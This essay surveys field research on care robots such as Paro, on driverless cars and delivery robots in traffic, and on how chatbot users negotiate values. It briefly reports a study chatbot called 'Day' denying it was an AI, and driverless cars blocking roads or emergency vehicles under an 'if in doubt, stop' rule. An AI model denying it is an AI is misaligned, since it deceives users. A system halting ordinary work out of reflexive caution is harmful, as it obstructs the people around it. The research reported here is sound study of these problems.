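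One resident, whom the researchers call R-E, liked Paro from the start. She usually talked to it as if it were a real animal, although she had talked with the researchers about it being a robot. A newcomer who saw this told her, "You are a nut!" R-E smiled and said nothing. After R-E left, the newcomer looked at Paro for a while and asked staff about it. Then she went over, petted it and asked, "Who are you? Where do you come from?"

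R-E does not seem to have been deceived in any ordinary sense. People talk to cars and to photographs of dead husbands without expecting an answer. Her case weakens the claim that anyone who responds warmly to a robot must be mistaken about it.

The Sparrows have an answer to this, because they also count unconscious reactions to a robot's behaviour as delusions. But if an involuntary reaction is enough, someone who cries at a film is also deluded, and few people would say the film has harmed her. Defining delusion this broadly makes it harder to show that every delusion does harm.

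Paro did upset R-E, by seeming to dislike her. The second time she talked to it, it kept moving its head, and she tried to work out what it was looking at. Eventually she asked, "Are you mad at me?" and "Do you want me to leave?" The philosophers who made the argument from deception had worried about false affection and had not predicted this reaction. Telling R-E that Paro was a robot would probably not have helped, since she already knew that.

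The study provides little evidence about residents who could not discuss Paro. Many residents in the activity area had dementia and spent much of the time asleep or staring at the television. The researchers recorded what people did and said, which does not show what a silent resident believed.

### Company with and without the robot

Residents of the American home responded little to Paro unless other people helped. A resident with late-stage dementia and severe hearing loss took no interest until staff showed her how to pet it. In a later session her family encouraged her, and she began talking about the robot with the other residents at the table. *Interaction Expands Function* (2015), which also reports three months of observation with Paro in a public part of a nursing home, found that watching others use the robot affected how nursing staff judged its usefulness.

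Organised sessions produced clearer benefits. In *Situated Analysis of Interactions between Cognitively Impaired Older Adults* (2013), Chang, Šabanović and Huber analysed videos of an eight-week group activity with Paro and found that participants touched and talked more. The Humanist's *Paro the Robotic Seal* reports even better results from a six-month trial by Front Porch, a Californian care provider. Front Porch said that Paro increased social behaviour in 97 percent of isolated residents and calmed 60 percent of those who were typically anxious. But Front Porch was assessing its own programme, and if staff sat with residents while they held the robot, their presence could explain much of the improvement.

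Paro can also draw someone away from other people. James Wright, an anthropologist, spent seven months at a Japanese care home he calls Sakura and followed trials of three robots there. *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (Hundt, 2024) retells his account of Ito, a resident with dementia who was fond of animals. She wanted to eat with Paro and take it back to her room, and she spoke to people less often. Some staff thought the robot was good for her, but others feared it was making her dementia worse by encouraging her to withdraw.

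So Paro may replace human contact for one resident and prompt it for another. A care home would have to find out which was happening for each resident, because an average could hide both effects.

### A lifting robot and a vacuum cleaner

Sakura had 37 care staff and 80 residents, whose average age was 89. Besides Paro, it tried Hug, which lifts people, and Pepper, a humanoid robot that leads recreation.

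The Sparrows had said that robots might do some good by lifting people, provided that homes did not cut staff. Wright says that Sakura's workers rejected the lifting robot Hug perhaps more than any other robot, even though more than 80 percent of them reported back pain. In an interview with Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, he explains that they wanted to care with their own hands. One said that the machine moved residents around "like a piece of luggage". Hundt adds that lifting was usually a time for jokes and gossip, which Hug made harder. The robot was also too big for some rooms and corridors, and staff had to move it to each resident before using it.

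The home later bought robot vacuum cleaners because care workers disliked cleaning the floors. The Sparrows had been wary of cleaning robots because a cleaner may be the only person a resident talks to all day, but at Sakura the valuable conversation took place during lifting.

This supports the Sparrows' view that frail people get much of their human contact from physical tasks such as lifting. But they had thought a lifting robot might improve care as long as the home kept its staff and their hours. At Sakura, Hug interfered with this contact even with a care worker there to operate it. Without observing the lifts, it is easy to miss this problem, because back pain is more obvious than the loss of joking between staff and residents. The finding does not settle whether staff should keep hurting their backs to preserve that contact. A worker with a slipped disc might reasonably prefer Hug,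 and so might a resident who is embarrassed to be carried by someone her granddaughter's age.

### Did robots replace staff?

These robots could not have replaced the staff at Sakura. Wright found that they gave staff more tasks, because somebody had to clean, store, update and move them. They also made parts of the work less skilled and raised costs. According to Anne Allison's review of *Robots Won't Save Japan*, Wright's book about the fieldwork, the manager adopted none of the three robots after six-week trials. Wright also interviewed managers and staff at several other Japanese homes that had bought care robots, as well as people from robotics companies. Their accounts suggested that staff and residents had largely stopped using the machines within a few months.

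This is evidence against the Sparrows' prediction that robots would lead homes to employ fewer people. But Wright also found that the robots increased the distance between staff and residents, because staff spent time looking after machines. Residents can lose human contact even when the number of staff stays the same.

Sakura was only one home, trying robots from the 2010s, and figures for the whole of Japan are harder to interpret. Allison cites a 2019 study of more than 9,000 eldercare facilities, in which only about 10 percent had introduced any care robot. Experience Life's *Can Robots Rescue Our Nursing Homes?* reports that almost three-quarters of Japanese nursing homes used at least one robot in 2022. Most of these were monitoring devices, such as bed pads and sensors that warn staff when someone may fall. The figures may differ partly because the studies counted different things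 as robots, and adoption may also have grown.

The wider evidence on jobs does not support the Sparrows' prediction either. The World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021) describes studies suggesting that robots increased some employment opportunities and helped to reduce turnover among care workers. But the homes that bought robots may have already been expanding. A home could also hire more people and still stop checking on residents in person at night, because the bed pad would raise the alarm. Staffing figures would not reveal this loss of visits, which the Sparrows worried about.

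The argument from deception does not apply to the type of robot that Japanese homes now use most, because people are unlikely to mistake a bed pad for a friend. Companion robots still attract more attention than their everyday use may justify. A researcher writing in Asia Times (2026) found still a big gap in Japan between staged demonstrations of robots and everyday care. One technology developer told the researcher that families and caregivers often welcomed efficiency, "but not at the cost of losing the human touch".

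### Warm care and cold technology

The developer's remark reflects a common belief that care from people is warm and technology is cold. In *Caring devices*, Pols tested this belief by studying a device that supported terminally ill cancer patients at home.

Patients in the Dutch province of Friesland used the device, a white box connected to the telephone line. Each day it displayed questions about their symptoms, their mood and how they were coping with the approach of death. Patients answered by pressing buttons, and worrying answers alerted a nurse at the hospital. Patients told Pols that they felt extremely well looked after, though asking a dying person about death through a box might seem cold. One widow said that the questions had led her and her husband to talk about difficult subjects, such as how to discuss things with their children. One man liked dealing with his illness for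 a few minutes and then getting on with his day.

Human care was not always warm. According to Medicina Narrativa's summary of Pols's chapter, some patients had met indifferent professionals or seen relationships break down when they fell ill. The summary also says the device strengthened bonds that were already good, so patients without such bonds might have gained less. Research in shared flats for people with dementia, described in Berliner Gazette's *Politics of Elderly Care*, similarly found that the contrast between warm care and cold technology did not match daily life.

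Pols thinks warmth is not enough to make care good, because patients also need clinical knowledge. She proposes judging care by "fit", meaning how well it suits the individual patient's situation. This standard explains how a list of questions could comfort one person and irritate another. The standard is less useful when people disagree about the fit, as Sakura's staff did about Ito and Paro.

Pols's study is stronger evidence against the charge of coldness than against the charge of deception. The patients had a real nurse who would respond to their answers, so they could feel cared for through the box without thinking that it cared about them. Paro does not connect its users to a nurse. However, Pols and Ingunn Moser had argued in 2009 that people come to love both robot pets and telecare devices, partly because these organise their relations with a nurse or with fellow patients. The American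 study fits that description, since Paro gave the residents at the table something to talk about.

### Contentment and dignity

The Sparrows could still object to Paro even if every resident were delighted with it. They expected some people to become attached to robots and be happier for it, but complained that these people would have only the appearance of what they wanted.

In a later paper, *Robots in aged care*, Robert Sparrow acknowledges that pessimistic forecasts about the technology may prove wrong. His argument also relies on the value of respect and recognition, and he notes that recognition of a person's worth can be genuine or fake. He accepts that human carers do not always provide respect or recognition, but says people widely regard this as a moral failing.

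Evidence that residents benefit from a robot cannot refute this objection. The developers of a humanoid robot called Alice reported in *Robots Humanize Care* that professional caregivers' moral concerns did not match the benefits that lonely older people seemed to get from such robots. A caregiver could accept those benefits and still think a lonely woman deserved a visitor. The woman might also be content with the robot because she had stopped expecting visitors.

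Fieldwork can show who is worried about dignity. Allison writes that some of Sakura's residents did not mind the robots or even welcomed them, especially Paro, and that the objections came from staff. Staff knew the residents well and may have noticed humiliations that residents were too polite to mention. But their own dignity was also involved. Hundt quotes Wright's observation that, for some workers, Hug seemed to diminish "the value and dignity of their own work". That complaint is legitimate, but it is different from saying that the machine demeans the person in the sling.

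The Sparrows wanted older people to decide the matter themselves. They proposed a deliberative poll, in which a representative sample of older people would question both roboticists and critics before voting. They would compare robots with realistic alternatives, such as more expensive human care or shorter visits from a person. The Sparrows expected such a poll to reject most of the proposed uses. At Sakura, by contrast, the manager decided which robots to keep, and in the American home the researchers decided when to bring Paro out.

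A vote for companion robots would also weaken the charge of deception, since the voters would know what they were choosing. A resident who disagreed with the majority could still refuse to have a robot on her lap.

### Residents with dementia

A deliberative poll would leave out many of the people care homes use Paro with. Someone with advanced dementia may be told at breakfast that Paro is a robot and forget by lunch. If she then believes that a live animal is pleased to see her, she is mistaken in the way the Sparrows describe. Their factual claim is therefore most plausible for the residents who are least able to discuss it.

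The harm is harder to establish. The Sparrows say that people want real affection, not merely the belief that they have it. She probably wanted that when she was well, but she may no longer be able to tell the difference or care about it. Philosophers disagree about how far a person's earlier wishes should govern her care once she can no longer understand them, and observing her with the seal will not resolve that disagreement.

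It could help to find out what Paro does for Ito. Hundt, a reviewer, complains that Wright described Ito's behaviour and the staff's opinions of it but did not examine her own point of view. Drawing partly on research about autistic people and hospital patients with dementia, Hundt guesses that Paro may have soothed her or given her an acceptable excuse to leave a noisy room. If so, taking it away and pressing her to socialise might deny her autonomy. Staff could test these guesses by offering her a quiet table and seeing whether she stayed, or by comparing how much she talked on days with and without Paro. They would also need to watch for distress when they put it away.

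Staff can avoid deceiving her without correcting her all day. They can introduce Paro as a robot, answer honestly if she asks whether it is alive, and not tell her that it loves her. Its fur and eyes still encourage her to think it is alive, as the Sparrows might object. But an appealing appearance is not by itself a lie, and the fur and eyes had the same appeal for R-E, who knew what Paro was.

A talking robot is a harder case because it can make false statements about its feelings. Its software might make it tell her every morning that it missed her, and she may not remember the nurse's explanation that it has no feelings. The manufacturer could at least leave that sentence out.

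## Road traffic: moral dilemmas compared with observed driving

A care home can try a robot for six weeks and send it back, but people in the street can't choose whether to encounter driverless cars and delivery robots. They usually meet one for a few seconds, with nobody there to explain it. Philosophers and engineers have written a great deal about what a driverless car should do in an unavoidable crash. Researchers who film traffic study how people and machines work out who goes first, which happens far more often than such crashes.

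### From the tram to the driverless car

Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967, in an article about abortion. A runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless its driver steers it onto another track, where it will kill one. Most people think he may do so. In a variant that Judith Jarvis Thomson published in 1976, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people think this is wrong, even though one person dies and five live in both cases.

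Foot explained such differences by arguing that negative duties, such as the duty not to kill, usually outweigh positive duties, such as the duty to rescue. The tram driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill as few people as possible. Someone on the footbridge who does nothing has not killed the five, and he may not kill one man to rescue them.

In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) counts dozens of recent articles that apply Philippa Foot's trolley problem to driverless cars. In a typical version, a car about to crash can either hit a group of pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill its passenger. A human driver would have no time to think, but the car's makers have years, so people can reasonably ask them what they decided.

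### The Moral Machine survey

Edmond Awad and colleagues turned such cases into an online game called the Moral Machine and published the results in 2018. Each screen showed two possible outcomes of a crash, and the player chose one. The scenarios varied nine factors: whether the victims were humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, many or few, men or women, young or old, fit or unfit, of high or low status, and crossing legally or illegally, and whether the car had to swerve. The team collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

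Players around the world tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied among three broad groups of countries. The "Western" group included North America and much of Europe. Players in the "Eastern" group, which included Japan and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for the young than players elsewhere. Those in the "Southern" group, made up largely of Latin American countries, had a stronger preference for the young and a weaker preference for humans over pets. These are averages among people who had internet access and chose to play, so they may not describe whole populations.

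Awad and colleagues argued that society would need to know how people expect cars to divide the risk of harm. Awad has said that the survey's purpose was purely descriptive. But he and two of his co-authors also helped write a proposal for a "voting-based system for ethical decision making", in which a machine would decide by combining people's answers when there was no agreed principle. Under that proposal, the survey's results would determine what counts as the right decision.

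### Why LaCroix objects

LaCroix compares this use of the survey with a machine learning benchmark, which is a dataset plus a way of scoring a system against it. A benchmark for recognising images works because a picture labelled "apple" shows an apple. In the moral version, the data are survey answers, and the score measures how closely the machine agrees with the average player. A car could score perfectly by sparing executives before cleaners, if most players preferred that.

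LaCroix's deeper objection is that using a dilemma to check whether a machine has answered correctly is a category mistake, because a dilemma has no right answer by design. Philosophers change one detail of a case at a time until people's reactions change, then try to explain which detail made the difference. LaCroix therefore holds that the trolley problem supports only a conditional conclusion, that if people's intuitions are roughly as described, a given principle explains them.

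Someone who thinks there are no moral facts could reply that public opinion is the best available measure. LaCroix accepts this but says that researchers should then describe their results as measuring social acceptability. The label matters commercially because a manufacturer would much rather advertise a car as ethical than as consistent with the average response in an online game.

The claim that moral dilemmas have no right answer is too strong. Foot thought the tram driver should steer towards the one man, and a utilitarian would agree. LaCroix also allows that if philosophers ever established the correct moral theory, researchers could use dilemmas to test machines against it. The claim is strongest as an objection to treating the result of a vote as the right answer.

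This does not affect another use of dilemmas, which is to make designers state what they are trading off. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a rescue robot. If the robot's designers are consequentialists, it should go to the larger group of victims. If they think that everyone has a right to an equal chance of rescue, group size should not decide where it goes. A designer who has never considered a choice between two groups may not notice that the software already reflects one of these views.

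Such trade-offs also occur outside crashes. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a car can pass a cyclist at one of two distances:

| Position when passing | Chance of killing the cyclist | Chance of killing someone in an oncoming car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 3 in 100 million | 1 in 100 million | 4 in 100 million |
| Further out | 1 in 100 million | 2 in 100 million | 3 in 100 million |

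When a self-driving car overtakes a cyclist, moving further out lowers the total risk but doubles the risk to people in the oncoming car, who gain nothing from it. The designer has to choose how much distance to leave, and the car will use that distance every time it overtakes. A dilemma with one cyclist and one oncoming driver is a good way to find out how much weight the designer gives to each.

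Moral dilemmas help less when the problem lies in something they take for granted. In every Moral Machine scenario, the car has correctly identified everyone in front of it. In 2018, a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. LaCroix reports that the system had alternated between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and another object. Players of the Moral Machine could also say whether a car should favour people who cross legally over jaywalkers, but according to LaCroix, the Tempe car's software made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing.

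### A family at the kerb

In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen looked at more ordinary encounters. Companies keep their cars' road performance largely secret, so the researchers analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts filmed while testing the cars. The cars were Waymos and Teslas, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions*.

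The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes one clip, from a residential street in the United States:

1. A family of four is standing at the kerb, where there is no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows down. When a human driver does this, it usually means that the family may cross.
2. The two adults wave the car on, which amounts to declining the offer.
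3. The car stops beside them anyway and stays there for 11 seconds. A driver who stops after someone has waved him on seems to be insisting, and at some point it becomes awkward to refuse.
4. The family steps into the road, and the car starts to move. They jump back onto the pavement.
5. A passenger in the back opens a window and shouts an apology, explaining that the car is driving itself.

The car slowed near pedestrians and stopped rather than pass close to them, and each action looks cautious by itself. The sequence was dangerous because the long stop persuaded the family to step out. If the car had driven past steadily when they waved, they would probably have stayed on the kerb. The stop was also slightly rude, since the family had offered to wait and the car made them wait longer. The passenger apologised to make up for the behaviour of a car that he or she was not driving.

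The family behaved as though they were negotiating with a driver over who should wait. This was reasonable because people on the road rely heavily on one another's movements. Video from India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States shows road users coordinating through gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Brown (2024), in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads*, says that people combine these to make and accept offers, make requests, and show urgency and preferences.

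Other drivers read messages into a car's movements whether or not its designers intended them. Vice's *Driving Is Social, Autonomous Cars Aren’t, Argues Computer Scientist* describes videos of Teslas on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. In one, a motorist makes a polite gesture and the Tesla cuts him off. In another, a driver takes a gap between two self-driving cars as an invitation to merge, although the software was only keeping a safe distance. An engineer who widened that gap for safety would unintentionally make it look more like an invitation.

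Enthusiasts choose which videos to film and upload, so the collection is not a sound basis for estimating how often cars behave like this. A camera in the back seat does not record why the software made the car move off. The cars have also changed since 2023, though in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) Brown still considered the general problem unsolved and said that a self-driving system has to understand social interactions on the road. Researchers cannot tell from awkward encounters whether driverless cars injure more or fewer people than human drivers do; they need crash records and distances driven for that.

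### Robots on the pavement

For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) recorded their own video of delivery robots, about 12 hours over three days in the English towns of Milton Keynes and Northampton. The robots, made by Starship Technologies, are knee-high, have six wheels and weigh about 35 kilograms. The team ordered coffee and other goods and followed the robots that brought them, or followed robots they came across. Hannah Pelikan also spent a week observing robots in Tallinn, Estonia.

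People sometimes helped the robots, for example by pressing the button at a crossing, and one pedestrian pulled a robot's antenna. Mostly they got out of the way without paying much attention. Two people walking side by side went into single file and squeezed past a lamp post. Another twisted sideways and lifted a bag. Pelikan and colleagues use the term "accommodation work" for the small things people do so that a robot can get through.

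In one ten-second episode, a worker taking a delivery at a restaurant was putting traffic cones around an open basement door when a delivery robot approached. He pulled his trolley back, pulled it in further as the robot turned, and then moved the trolley's front end as well. He returned to the cones only after the robot had room to pass. A record of the robot's journey would show a successful delivery but omit the worker, who had left a hole in the pavement partly unguarded while he made room.

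A window cleaner also stopped work to let a robot pass. People who are given room usually hurry through, but this robot seemed to slow down. He said "Come on, then," and "Hurry up," then gave it a little kick. Someone who saw only the kick might report it as vandalism, but in the full recording he seems impatient because he had made way for the robot and it was slow to pass.

Robots on the pavement also made cautious stops, which could turn them into obstacles for pedestrians. One pedestrian nearly tripped over a robot that braked so sharply in front of them that its back wheels left the ground. A person could see nothing in its way, only some markings on the ground. Pelikan and colleagues saw many such incidents and experienced some themselves.

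Three days in two towns is a small sample, and the study did not include the remote operators who monitor the robots and may have affected the robots' behaviour. Among later studies, *Walking with Robots* (2026) uses video to analyse how people and robots interact in transit spaces. In *Hello, I’m Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) walked along with delivery robots on crowded city streets, because most earlier studies had used prototypes in controlled experiments or more structured forms of observation.

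### Is giving way a moral matter?

Yielding means letting someone else go first by slowing, stopping or making room in a way they can recognise. Courtesy on the road often means yielding when no rule requires it. People express both mainly through movement, so an interviewer who asks drivers about their values may never hear of them.

These may be only conventions, like driving on the left. A common test is whether an action would still be wrong if the custom were different. By that test, much of the signalling is conventional. A flash of the headlights can mean "go ahead" in one country and "keep out of my way" in another, and neither usage is morally better.

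Once the family at the kerb had reason to think the car was waiting for them, moving off put them in danger, whatever the local customs. As with the care home that kept Sunday afternoons free for visitors, custom settles only what the duty requires. Here it determines what counts as an invitation to cross.

Traffic law leaves much to drivers' judgement. *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship* (2022) notes that the rules for turning across traffic often require little more than yielding and proceeding when safe. They do not specify the gap, so engineers who program a car to enter a roundabout have to choose one. A very large gap protects the passengers but can hold up everyone behind them, perhaps including an ambulance. Data on the gaps that human drivers accept would show what other road users expect, but not whether those gaps are safe enough, since the data would include impatient drivers.

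Small courtesies can also add up to an unfair arrangement. Lifting a bag out of one robot's way takes almost no effort, but if hundreds of robots a day use a pavement, the people on it are giving a delivery company free labour. Pelikan and colleagues point out that accommodating a robot does not mean accepting it, and that accommodation normally implies some give and take. The restaurant worker moved his trolley three times, and the robot could do very little for him in return.

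Someone in a wheelchair may not be able to move aside for a delivery robot if that means squeezing past a lamp post or going down the kerb. On American campuses, people have described these robots both as a benefit to disabled people, who can have food brought to them, and as an obstacle in their path. Averaging these opinions would do little to help a student whose way is blocked.

### What a carmaker paid to find out

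Some fieldwork has focused on the people inside the car. Eliot Salandy Brown (not Barry Brown) and Katy Osborn presented *The Human Agency Driverless Cars Must Preserve* (2019) at EPIC, a conference on ethnography in industry. They worked for ReD Associates, the consultancy behind grounded ethics. An automotive company they call "A Auto" commissioned their study in 2016 to learn what driverless vehicles could offer people.

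Over five weeks, researchers met 32 people and visited five businesses that ran vehicle fleets. They spent a day or two with people in five cities, riding along on their journeys. They also observed how people worked with other automated systems, including a surgical robot and a self-driving tractor. The team had planned to ride in driverless cars at the client's testing ground but dropped this for logistical reasons.

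Brown and Osborn concluded that people value control more in some activities than in others. They were glad to hand over tasks they found tedious, such as working out how much fertiliser to order, but resisted automation of whatever was central to a role they cared about, such as being a good father. The same task could matter differently to different people, as cooking may be a chore to a busy parent and a source of pride to someone who loves having guests. Even with tedious tasks, people wanted to see what the system was doing and be able to step in. They also preferred a machine with clear limits to one that seemed human and then disappointed them.

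The trolley problem leaves this out, since its passengers are only people to save or sacrifice. The point may also apply to courtesy. Letting a neighbour pull out of her drive takes little skill, but a driver might regard it as part of being a decent neighbour and dislike having software decide against it.

The evidence for all this is thin. Brown and Osborn describe their principles as universal on the basis of 32 people and a handful of site visits, none of which involved a driverless car. They could not publish the main model of human needs because it was confidential. They admit that the client sometimes found the findings hard to use because they were so general. The client wanted to know what its future customers would value, so the study offers little evidence about pedestrians.

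Carmakers have also paid for research on people outside the vehicle. Nissan hired social scientists to help its cars behave acceptably towards pedestrians and cyclists, and *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) describes the difficulty of turning their observations into something an algorithm could use. Barry Brown says in *The halting problem* (2021) that the Wallenberg WASP-HS programme in Sweden supported his video project. The same programme and a British research council funded the delivery robot study. Public or charitable funding does not guarantee good findings, but it makes it easier for researchers to report problems with a company's car, such as that it frightened a family.

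### Robotaxis in San Francisco

When companies began running driverless taxis in San Francisco, a car that stopped for no apparent reason could disrupt a neighbourhood. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) reproduces a post from January 2023 about six Cruise cars that had stopped at an intersection for 20 minutes. Two were on the wrong side of the road, traffic was at a standstill, and people "didn't know what to do". Other drivers can shout at a human driver who blocks a junction, or wave him forward, but these cars had nobody in the driving seat to respond.

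City officials sent letters of protest to the state regulator, and the companies described these letters as a standard part of the process. Some residents took direct action against the cars. Pelikan and colleagues connect these protests with accommodation work, because the service needed people's cooperation but gave them little say. In the terms used for care homes, the protests were refusal, although the protesters could not refuse the service itself.

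Driverless cars also stopped near emergency vehicles, according to The Conversation's *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting*, the original version of Barry Brown's article. Under the rule "if in doubt, stop", stopping counts as taking no action, much as the designers of the Thai eye-screening system counted a rejected photograph as no result. But a stopped car can get in the way of a fire crew that needs to lay a hose.

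A rule that a car should clear the road after a collision can be worse than one that makes it stay put. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. The car stopped, then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her underneath. Clearing the road is normally considerate, but a person would have looked for her first.

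These reports are from 2023 and early 2024. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, and Waymo has since expanded to more cities, so the reports are weak evidence of how often a robotaxi blocks a street in 2026. They come mostly from onlookers and officials. A fieldworker could learn different things by spending a month with a fire crew or riding with blind passengers. A blind passenger may value travelling without having to deal with a driver, but may also need someone to tell her which side of the road the car has left her on.

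### Varying a real case

An observer could film traffic for years without recording a car that could avoid one victim only by hitting another, so anyone who wants to know what a principle implies in that situation has to imagine it. The imagined cases leave out nearly everything that went wrong at the kerb, where no one was going to die if the car kept moving and no principle about whom to sacrifice would have helped.

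A designer could combine the two methods by varying the recorded encounter, as Foot and Thomson varied the tram case. In the variations, the adults might not wave, the car might wait for two seconds instead of 11, or one of the children might already have stepped off the kerb. If people think the car should have driven on in the original case but not when a child is in the road, the designer has learned that the child's position matters and can ask whether the car can detect it. This is close to what LaCroix says thought experiments are for, and it starts from a situation that the car's designers can expect to meet again.

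## Chatbots and AI agents: values in conversation and in delegation

A chatbot can reply to the person using it, whereas the driverless car had no way to answer a wave from the family at the kerb. A woman who asks a chatbot to help with a letter to her landlord, for example, can say that the draft is too meek, get a firmer one, and object to that as well.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, with access to files, accounts or tools. It might write to a user's landlord while the user is asleep, so the user has to decide beforehand how much of their e-mail it may read and whether it may send anything without their approval.

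She may be negotiating values in both cases, but the evidence available to researchers is a transcript of her argument with the chatbot and little more than a settings file for the conditions she sets for the agent. She may not find out what those conditions allowed until the morning.

### Arguing with a chatbot

Much research on aligning AI with human values assumes that developers choose the values in advance, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and then train a model to follow them. Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, studied what users do when a model's answer seems wrong to them. They recruited 12 people who used chatbots as research assistants and gave them a diary form two weeks before a workshop. Each entry recorded the request, the response that seemed wrong, what the participant did about it and how it turned out.

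One participant asked the chatbot for publications on antislavery movements and got mostly American material. Another asked how to protect distressed participants in a study, and the chatbot suggested that leaving out people in a mental health crisis would make the research less faithful to lived experience.

Most participants who tried to fix a response wrote another prompt. They added examples, named authors or told the model which terms to avoid, and one used "a bit of angry wording". Another opened a new session so that earlier mistakes would not carry over. But one participant had no interest in learning prompting tricks, and another spent longer asking for a drawing than it would have taken to draw it.

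The diary was for recording any response that "didn't quite fit", so it also collected invented references and code that didn't run. Correcting these errors seldom involves deciding what a value requires. The advice about people in crisis is a better example of value negotiation, because the researcher disagreed with the chatbot's answer over what respect for participants meant.

Participants rarely named a value until the workshops, where the organisers asked them what had been at stake in each incident. They then mentioned research integrity, sustainability and human care, among others. Their answers show how people explain their irritation to colleagues afterwards, which may differ from what irritated them at the time.

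When asked to imagine better tools, workshop participants proposed a world map showing where an answer's material came from, sliders for weighing one value against another, and a daily limit on use. Some groups considered not using the model at all a reasonable response to a conflict. These proposals go well beyond anything in the diaries, and participants who suggested a daily limit may not keep to one.

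A biased answer may be more upsetting when it comes from an AI companion, a chatbot that people use as a friend or romantic partner. *User-driven Value Alignment* (Fan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines users who try to correct such statements. According to Arzberger and colleagues' summary, these users confront the companion, rephrase their prompts, withdraw, or find ways to cope emotionally. Confronting the companion and withdrawing are examples of argument and refusal, two of the forms of negotiation described for the medication robot.

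A user who wins an argument with a companion chatbot about its behaviour has usually changed only her own conversations. If the chatbot apologises and stops making jokes about women, it may still make them to other users, because talking to a model does not by itself retrain it. The company might use her complaint in later training, but the company would decide how to interpret it.

Researchers can use chat logs to measure how often a model resists its users. For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Anthropic used its own model to label the values that Claude expressed in roughly 300,000 conversations. Claude supported users' values far more often than it resisted them, and it resisted strongly in only about 3 percent of the conversations. Unlike diaries, which rely partly on memory, logs record the conversation directly, but they omit what users do after the chat ends. Researchers may therefore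 be unable to tell whether a user accepted Claude's objection or tried another chatbot.

### A portrait drawn from small talk

Users might need to correct a chatbot less if it could work out what they value. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested how well a model could do this and what people thought of the result. Twenty people, averaging about 23 years old, chatted with "Day", a version of Claude that the researchers had told to act like a good friend. Its instructions did not mention values. On average, participants chatted for 3.3 hours over 23.8 days, about jobs, boyfriends, gaming and lunch. In one exchange Day denied being an AI. This would be hard to defend in a care home, though these participants had signed up to talk to a chatbot.

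Each participant also filled in a 57-question survey that measures 19 values on a six-point scale. The model then answered the same questions on the participant's behalf, using only the chats. It matched the participant's score exactly 30.1 percent of the time and came within one point 63.6 percent of the time. Two scores chosen at random would be within one point of each other 44 percent of the time, because 16 of the 36 possible pairs are that close, so the model beat chance by only about 19 percentage points on the second measure.

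The results also varied by value. For the freedom to develop one's own ideas, three-quarters of the model's scores were within one point, but agreement beyond chance was almost zero. Nearly everyone probably rated that value highly, so the model could come close without using any information about the individual.

Participants gave an average rating of 3.95 out of 5 when asked whether the model's chart of their conversations represented their values accurately. But in a blind comparison, 15 of the 20 preferred the value profile from their own survey to the one the model had inferred.

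In another blind test, the model answered questions in each participant's voice. Participants had written some of these questions themselves, such as "What does love mean to you?" For those questions, they rated the answers based on their chats 4.83 out of 6 for resemblance to themselves. Answers based only on their survey scores got 4.62, so weeks of conversation added little beyond the questionnaire. Answers from a deliberately opposite character got 2.27.

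The interviews are more revealing than the scores, because participants could read the model's reasons and sometimes changed their minds:

- One man had given 5 out of 6 to the importance of a secure and stable country. The model gave it 2, because he had never talked about it. He read this and said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."
- A woman had given 5 to caring for nature, and the model gave 2. She still thought she cared, but accepted that she did little about it.
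- Another man had given 5 to being wealthy. The model gave 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. He laughed and kept his answer.

The woman seems to have learned something, since the model's score led her to distinguish caring about something from acting on it. The man who changed his mind about security had less reason to do so. People leave many things they value out of small talk, so his not mentioning security was poor evidence that he didn't care about it. Yun and colleagues regard his reaction as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

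Researchers could test this by showing some participants a fluent explanation for a score that is too high and others an equally fluent one for a score that is too low. If people accept both, the explanations are persuading them regardless of their values. Asking participants again a month later would also show whether the change lasted.

Thirteen of the 20 participants left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. Most participants also worried about companies building value profiles of their users. A company that knew what someone cared about could sell to her more effectively, especially through a chatbot that seemed to understand her. Yun and colleagues call this danger "weaponized empathy".

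### What efficiency means at work

Before an employee types anything into an AI tool, she often has to settle with colleagues or a manager whether to use it. Cha, Wieczorek and Wong (2026) studied this in *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* with 15 UX professionals, who design or research the user experience of products. They held online group workshops, then interviewed almost all the participants individually.

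Cha and colleagues use the anthropologist David Graeber's distinction between value, meaning economic worth, and values, meaning moral and social commitments. A manager who says an AI tool adds value usually means it saves time or money. The researchers found that designers discussing efficiency were also discussing responsibility, trust and autonomy. Individual designers weighed the time saved against the skills they might lose and their worth as professionals. In teams, they negotiated collaboration, responsibility and rigour, and they also had to deal with their organisation's compliance requirements and established norms.

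Suppose a designer saves a day by using AI to summarise twelve customer interviews in ten minutes. A colleague who relies on the summary doesn't know whether anyone has read the interviews. If a mistake in the summary surfaces in a client meeting, somebody will have to answer for it. An extra day off might settle a complaint about workload, but it would not settle who should have checked the summary. By the test used earlier to separate bargaining from value negotiation, this dispute is about values as well as material benefits.

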